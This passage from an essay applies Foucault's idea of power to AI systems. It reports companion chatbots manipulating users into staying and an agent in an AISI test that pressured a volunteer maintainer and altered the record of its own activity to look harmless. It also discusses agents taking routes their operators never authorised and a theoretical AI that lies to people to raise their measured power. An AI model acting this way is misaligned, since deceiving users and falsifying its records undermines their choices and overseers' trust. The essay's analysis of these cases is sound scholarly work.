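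One answer is that people exercise the power and use the AI as a tool. For this to be true, someone must have a relevant aim, such as keeping users in an app, know roughly what the system does and keep it running. They need not have planned each message. This answer fits companion apps fairly well. De Freitas and his colleagues don't know whether the manipulative replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody planned, or whether designers know how common the replies are. But the companies have been able to read about them since 2025, and the example of Flourish suggests that a company can offer a companion without them. A company that knows about the replies and leaves them in place is choosing to influence its users this way.

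If people are the ones exercising power, a few of them may exercise a great deal of it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that computational systems let fewer people affect more choices in more people's lives. Hackenburg and colleagues write that even if two rival campaigns had the same persuasive AI, its supplier could favour one of them by deciding which positions the AI will argue for.

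The tool answer would fail where nobody had a relevant aim, or where the people in charge tried to stop the behaviour and couldn't. The maintainer's case comes close to this, because AISI's staff wanted to measure hacking skills and nobody there wanted to deceive a volunteer. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised, and that AI companies have huge incentives to prevent this but haven't managed to.

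Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people must take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them their tasks. He is right, but who should answer for the pressure is a separate question from who exerted it, just as a dog's owner has to pay for a bite that the dog inflicted.

Another answer is that the AI itself exercises power. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) holds that agents ultimately exercise all power, and that a system which only follows pre-programmed rules may be a tool. But Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users, which he thinks they can do without being conscious or morally responsible. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor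 in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It bases this on what the systems do and doesn't claim that they are persons.

An AI's effects on people aren't enough to show that it exercises power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention the ability to constrain choices and distribute resources, but a pay formula can do both, and few would say that the formula exercises power over drivers. Similarly, Jessie's answer to the goodbye kept people talking, even though it was a fixed sentence that the researchers could have printed on a card. Lazar's approach is more promising because it requires agency as well as effects. On this view, the AI needs at least something that works like an intention, meaning that it chooses what to do in pursuit of a goal and adjusts when the other person responds. The agent in AISI's test seems to have done this. When someone challenged its proposal in public,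 it altered the record of its earlier activity to look harmless.

This answer would be weaker if there were evidence that the agent would have done the same thing whatever the maintainer wrote. A stricter idea of agency would also count against it. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) describes a "volitional" view on which AI can't be an agent and is instead the outcome of a political process, whose legitimacy people can dispute. Someone who holds this view will go back to looking for the people responsible.

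Foucault also says that in a power relation the other must be "thoroughly recognized" as a person who acts. This is a difficulty because AISI can't yet say when the agent treated the people it contacted as real and when it treated them as part of a fictional exercise. But it may not matter much, since a poker player who bluffs an opponent he wrongly believes to be a computer program has still influenced how a person plays. The agent dealt with the maintainer as someone who might say no, and that may be all the recognition needed to influence a decision.

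If an AI can exercise power, people might also exercise power over it. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) uses the idea of pastoral power to compare training a model to check its own answers against written principles with confession and obedience, with the model in the believer's place. But for Foucault, only a free subject can be under power. Developers who adjust a model's internal settings are using capacity, as a carpenter does on wood. Whether giving an instruction to a finished model is different depends on whether the model could really have responded in another way. Varied output doesn't prove that it could, since dice rolls also vary.

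The remaining answer is that the whole arrangement exercises the power. This resembles what Foucault called nonsubjective power. It requires only that people pursue their own local aims, and nobody has to intend the result. With companion apps, trainers may reward answers that sound warm, managers may want longer conversations, and users may reply out of politeness. Together these could produce a chatbot that begs people to stay. In the maintainer's case, the arrangement includes Anthropic's training, AISI's settings and a project that accepts code from strangers.

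This answer explains how the opportunity arose, but it is less convincing if a single party could have changed the outcome. A companion chatbot company probably could have. AISI could have limited the agent's internet access or watched the exercise as it ran, and it is now introducing both measures. The answer also doesn't describe well what happened to the maintainer, who faced a series of messages about a particular piece of code rather than Anthropic's training methods.

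With companion apps, the companies are the best candidates for who exercises power, because they benefit from the longer conversations and can change the replies. In the maintainer's case, it is more accurate to say that the agent exercised power, as long as "action" in Foucault's definition means pursuing a goal and responding to what someone else does. That reading extends his account beyond the people he had in mind. Saying that the agent exercised power doesn't excuse AISI or Anthropic, just as a company isn't excused because its salesman thought of the lie himself.

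## What formal measures record: a choice among four routes

Working out who exercised power over the open-source maintainer meant looking closely at one incident. AI researchers have also tried to calculate power as a number, mostly to study AI systems that keep their own options open or to build systems that don't interfere with people's options. Two of these measures, empowerment and POWER, are simple enough to apply to a driver choosing between four roads.

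### Empowerment and POWER

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment puts a figure on this by asking how much an agent's actions could affect what it senses later. If X is the action and S is what the agent senses afterwards, then:

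Empowerment = max I(X; S), where I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S | X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, their entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin has 1 bit and four equally likely outcomes have 2. H(S | X) is the uncertainty about S that remains once X is known. I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S | X) is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The agent's empowerment is the highest value of I(X; S) across all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from action to result. When each action has one certain result, empowerment equals log₂ of the number of different results the agent can reach.

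Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many simple environments most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure in capitals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present situation, and R is the reward that a particular goal attaches to each situation. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount γ between 0 and 1. E is the average over randomly drawn goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present situation, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

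Both are measures of power-to, and like Morriss they count an ability even if nobody uses it.

### The driver's side

Suppose a driver has to take one of four roads. Each ends at a different beach, where he stays. Left alone, he has a 25 per cent chance of taking each road. A road company can offer him a bonus for taking the north road, or it can put locked gates across the other three.

The logit rule, a common way to predict such choices, makes the probability of each option proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its reward. Without a bonus, every road has a reward of 0 and so a weight of 1. A bonus of 3.3 raises the north road's weight to about 27.1. The driver then takes it with a probability of 27.1/30.1, or 90 per cent. The entropy of his choice falls from 2 bits to about 0.63.

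His empowerment starts at log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The bonus leaves it at 2 bits, because he can still reach all four beaches. The gates reduce it to log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

We calculate his POWER by drawing a random reward between 0 and 1 for each beach and letting him go to the best one. Because he stays there, the formula reduces to the average of the highest draw. All four draws fall below x with probability x⁴, which makes this average 0.8. The bonus doesn't change it, because POWER depends on the goals he might have and not on what the company is offering. Once the gates are locked, he can reach only the north beach, so his POWER falls to 0.5, the average of a single draw. The result depends on which goals go into the average. If they all favoured the north beach, locking the other roads would not reduce his POWER, much as the locked door made no difference to Locke's man while he was happy to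 stay.

Leaving out the bonus is not an error in either measure. Salge and colleagues point out that the maximum in the definition of empowerment assumes that whoever chooses the action is free to act and isn't bound to any pattern of behaviour, so the driver's habit of taking the bonus can't affect the result. In Foucault's terms, the two measures show whether the driver is a free subject, but they leave out how the company is acting on him, which is what Foucault wanted to study.

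### The company's side

Now suppose the company chooses which road to promote, and promotes each of the four equally often. Someone who doesn't know its choice has 2 bits of uncertainty about where the driver will go, and learning the choice reduces that to 0.63 bits. The company's influence on his route is the difference, about 1.37 bits. If the company uses gates instead, anyone who knows which road is open knows where he will go, so its influence is the full 2 bits.

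This calculation ranks the gates above the bonus. For Foucault, however, the gates are force, and only the bonus is power over which road the driver takes. His definition of power requires that the driver be able to refuse, but in this calculation refusals count as noise in the company's channel and reduce its influence.

The figure of 1.37 bits also depends on the assumption that the driver reacts to the bonus in a fixed way. If he learned to wait until the company offered more, each side would be adjusting to the other. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual definition of empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

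One can also measure influence from the driver's side. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as how far what an agent observes can influence what it does, and prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. Plasticity comes closer to Foucault's idea of acting on actions. If the company tows the driver's car to a beach of its choosing, it determines where he ends up without influencing what he does. If he reads a sign about the bonus and turns north, the company has influenced what he does. But it would also count as influence if he saw three locked gates and drove to the open road, or changed his route because of rain.

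### A bonus that nobody refuses

The company can raise the bonus until the driver almost never takes another road.

| What the company does | How often he takes the road it wants | Entropy of his choice (bits) | Company's influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 25% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Bonus of 1 | 48% | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| Bonus of 3.3 | 90% | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| Bonus of 5 | 98% | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| Bonus of 10 | 99.99% | 0.00 | 2.00 |
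| Gates on the other three roads | 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With a bonus of 10, a driver who makes the trip every day takes a different road about once in twenty years. Someone who watched him for a year couldn't tell whether the bonus or the gates kept him on his usual road. But his empowerment is still 2 bits, and he is still free by Foucault's test, which depends on what he could do, not how often he does it.

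The difference appears when he has a strong reason to go elsewhere. Suppose his daughter is in trouble at the south beach, and getting there is worth 12 to him. Under the logit rule he now turns down the bonus of 10 and drives south 88 per cent of the time. If the south road is gated, he can't get there however much he wants to.

This comparison assumes that his rare refusals are real choices. The logit rule doesn't explain why he sometimes takes another road, and the same figures could describe a driver who occasionally misreads a sign. If he would always obey a sign he read correctly, whatever reason he had not to, his rare trips south would be poor evidence of freedom.

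### Separating steering from closing roads

An obvious fix is to count the company's influence as power only while the driver keeps real alternatives, for instance at least 1 bit of empowerment. Its influence through a bonus of 3.3 would then count as 1.37 bits of power, and its influence through gates on three roads would not count.

But suppose the company gates two roads of its choice and the driver picks between the other two with equal probability. The company then has 1 bit of influence over his route, because knowing which roads are open halves the possibilities. The driver still has 1 bit of empowerment. The repair would therefore count the company's influence as power, although the company has only closed roads.

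Splitting the influence by how the company achieves it works better. Suppose the company gates two roads and offers a bonus of 3.3 for taking one of the other two. He then takes that road 96 per cent of the time, and the company's total influence is 1.78 bits, of which 1 bit comes from the gates and 0.78 from the bonus. Only the 0.78 bits would count as power over which road he takes. If the company gates three roads, all of its influence comes from the gates and its power is zero.

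The split still depends on someone deciding which roads are open. A road can be open on the map even if the driver has never heard of it or a gunman is waiting there. The calculation also leaves out whether the driver can make the company change its terms, so it can't detect domination.

### Tolls, bonuses and bluffs

The company could also get the driver onto the north road 90 per cent of the time by lowering the reward for each of the other roads by 3.3, because the logit rule depends only on differences between rewards. If it uses a toll, both measures may record the change, because a toll takes money that he could have used later. Turner and colleagues cite the saying "money is power", and Salge and colleagues list money in a bank account among the things that empowerment should cover.

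Suppose the driver has one coin, and every beach has a kiosk selling three kinds of snack for a coin each. At each beach he can buy one of the three or keep his coin, so the four beaches give him 16 outcomes, or 4 bits of empowerment. If every road except the one to the north beach has a one-coin toll, he has four outcomes at the north beach and only one at each of the other three. With seven outcomes, his empowerment falls to about 2.8 bits. If each outcome has its own random reward, his POWER falls from 0.94 to 0.88.

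Now suppose the company instead pays him an extra coin for going north. At the north beach he can keep both coins, buy one snack or buy two different ones, which gives him 19 possible outcomes in all and raises his empowerment to about 4.2 bits. So a toll counts as a loss of power for the driver and a bonus counts as a gain, even if both bring him to the north beach equally often. This makes some sense, since most people would rather receive a bonus than pay a toll. But a bonus that keeps a tired Uber driver working would then also count as increasing his power.

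If someone bluffs by pointing an unloaded gun at the driver and telling him to go north, he can still reach every beach alive. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate of it, which depends on what it believes about the world. The bluff lowers the driver's estimate but doesn't change his actual empowerment.

### Measures meant to protect people

More recent work has tried to give AI systems a measure of human power that they could protect. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from what people can achieve. They don't want an AI system to guess anyone's actual goals, so they consider every goal on a wide list. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a formula for individual power from a set of principles:

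Individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is roughly the probability that a person would reach goal g if they pursued it, reduced a little for delay. The AI system calculates it from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. The exponent ζ makes reliable success count for more than a gamble, and its suggested value is 2. Someone who can be sure of reaching any of four goals has 2 bits.

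The 2025 paper tested an earlier version of the measure in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a human's path. The simulated robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. The measure therefore handles the simplest kind of lock well.

Whether the measure also detects the bonus depends on how the driver is modelled. If wanting to reach a particular beach adds 5 to the reward of its road, then without a bonus he takes that road 98 per cent of the time under the logit rule, and his individual power is 1.94 bits, ignoring the reduction for delay. The figure stays at 1.94 if a driver with a destination in mind is modelled as ignoring bonuses. If he is modelled as tempted by them, a bonus of 3.3 on the north road lowers the figure to 1.63 bits, because he sometimes takes that road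 when he wanted to reach another beach, and a bonus of 10 lowers it almost to zero.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proposes another measure, goal revelation, which also responds to the bonus. It is how much an observer could learn about what a person wanted by watching what happened. If the driver always reached the beach he wanted, an observer would learn 2 bits from his route. When a bonus draws drivers with different destinations onto the same road, an observer learns less from their routes.

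| Measure of the driver's power | No bonus | Bonus of 3.3 | Bonus of 10 | Gates on the other three roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| POWER | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Individual power, if the model ignores bonuses (bits) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Individual power, if bonuses tempt the modelled driver (bits) | 1.94 | 1.63 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Goal revelation, if bonuses tempt the driver (bits) | 1.83 | 1.42 | 0.01 | 0 |

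The measures in the last two rows detect steering, but they don't distinguish a very large bonus from locked gates. They also count a driver who takes the money as failing to reach his goal, though he might say that he had changed his mind and now preferred the money to the beach. If the list of goals included having more money, the same bonus could raise his individual power.

Goal revelation can also be high when people get nothing they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two possible goals and a device that, 90 per cent of the time, achieves the one the person intends. The person's goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the device's two controls, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer can learn that each result means the person intended the other goal, but the person never gets what they intended. This would be like swapping the signs for the north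 and south beaches without telling the drivers.

Empowerment has a different weakness. It counts control over things nobody cares about. In another of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has three steps in which to act. One assistant gives them a board of seven switches that affect none of their four possible goals. Another lets them achieve any of the four. The board scores higher on empowerment, by 9 bits to 3.7. A ride-hailing app could similarly score well by letting drivers change the map colours, the voice and the ringtone, without giving them any say over their pay.

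For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. This gives a minimum value for goal revelation, which a company could calculate from its records if it knew each person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system to improve this figure, because rewarding the system for a better figure makes the figure unreliable as a measure.

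### False beliefs and power over others

An AI system that tried to increase people's individual power would itself arrange their choices. Heitzig and Potham's model includes people who make more mistakes when they have more options, so their AI system would limit how many it offers. In one version of the model, the best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably people choose what they want. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the system would offer about six. Someone facing a hundred possible careers might be grateful for a list of six, but the system would decide which six to show. The formula treats all goals alike, so it gives no reason to object if the same careers are always missing.

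Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their system might deceive people about how others will behave if the false beliefs helped them reach more goals. Suppose four drivers would all be stuck in traffic if they chose the same road. The system might name a different road to each driver as the quickest alternative, then tell each that the other three were taking the north road. All four would arrive sooner and have more individual power, but the system would have lied to each of them to influence their choice. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable when they increase people's power overall, and suggest a penalty for false beliefs as a possible remedy.

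They didn't study how far people can influence one another's power. Yet helping one person can easily harm another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a recent preprint in which an assistant that maximised one simulated person's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56 per cent of the test environments, depending on the conditions.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead examines real conversations with AI assistants. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which uses its categories, lists the three central ones as distortion of a person's view of reality, value judgments and actions. Under this approach, an assistant that falsely told a driver the south road was flooded could count as disempowering him, although his empowerment would still be 2 bits. *Who's in Charge?* leaves for future research the cases where AI narrows the range of actions available to people, so it doesn't cover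 the gates. It also found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trains its assistant to please users in the short term may therefore increase this kind of influence without meaning to.
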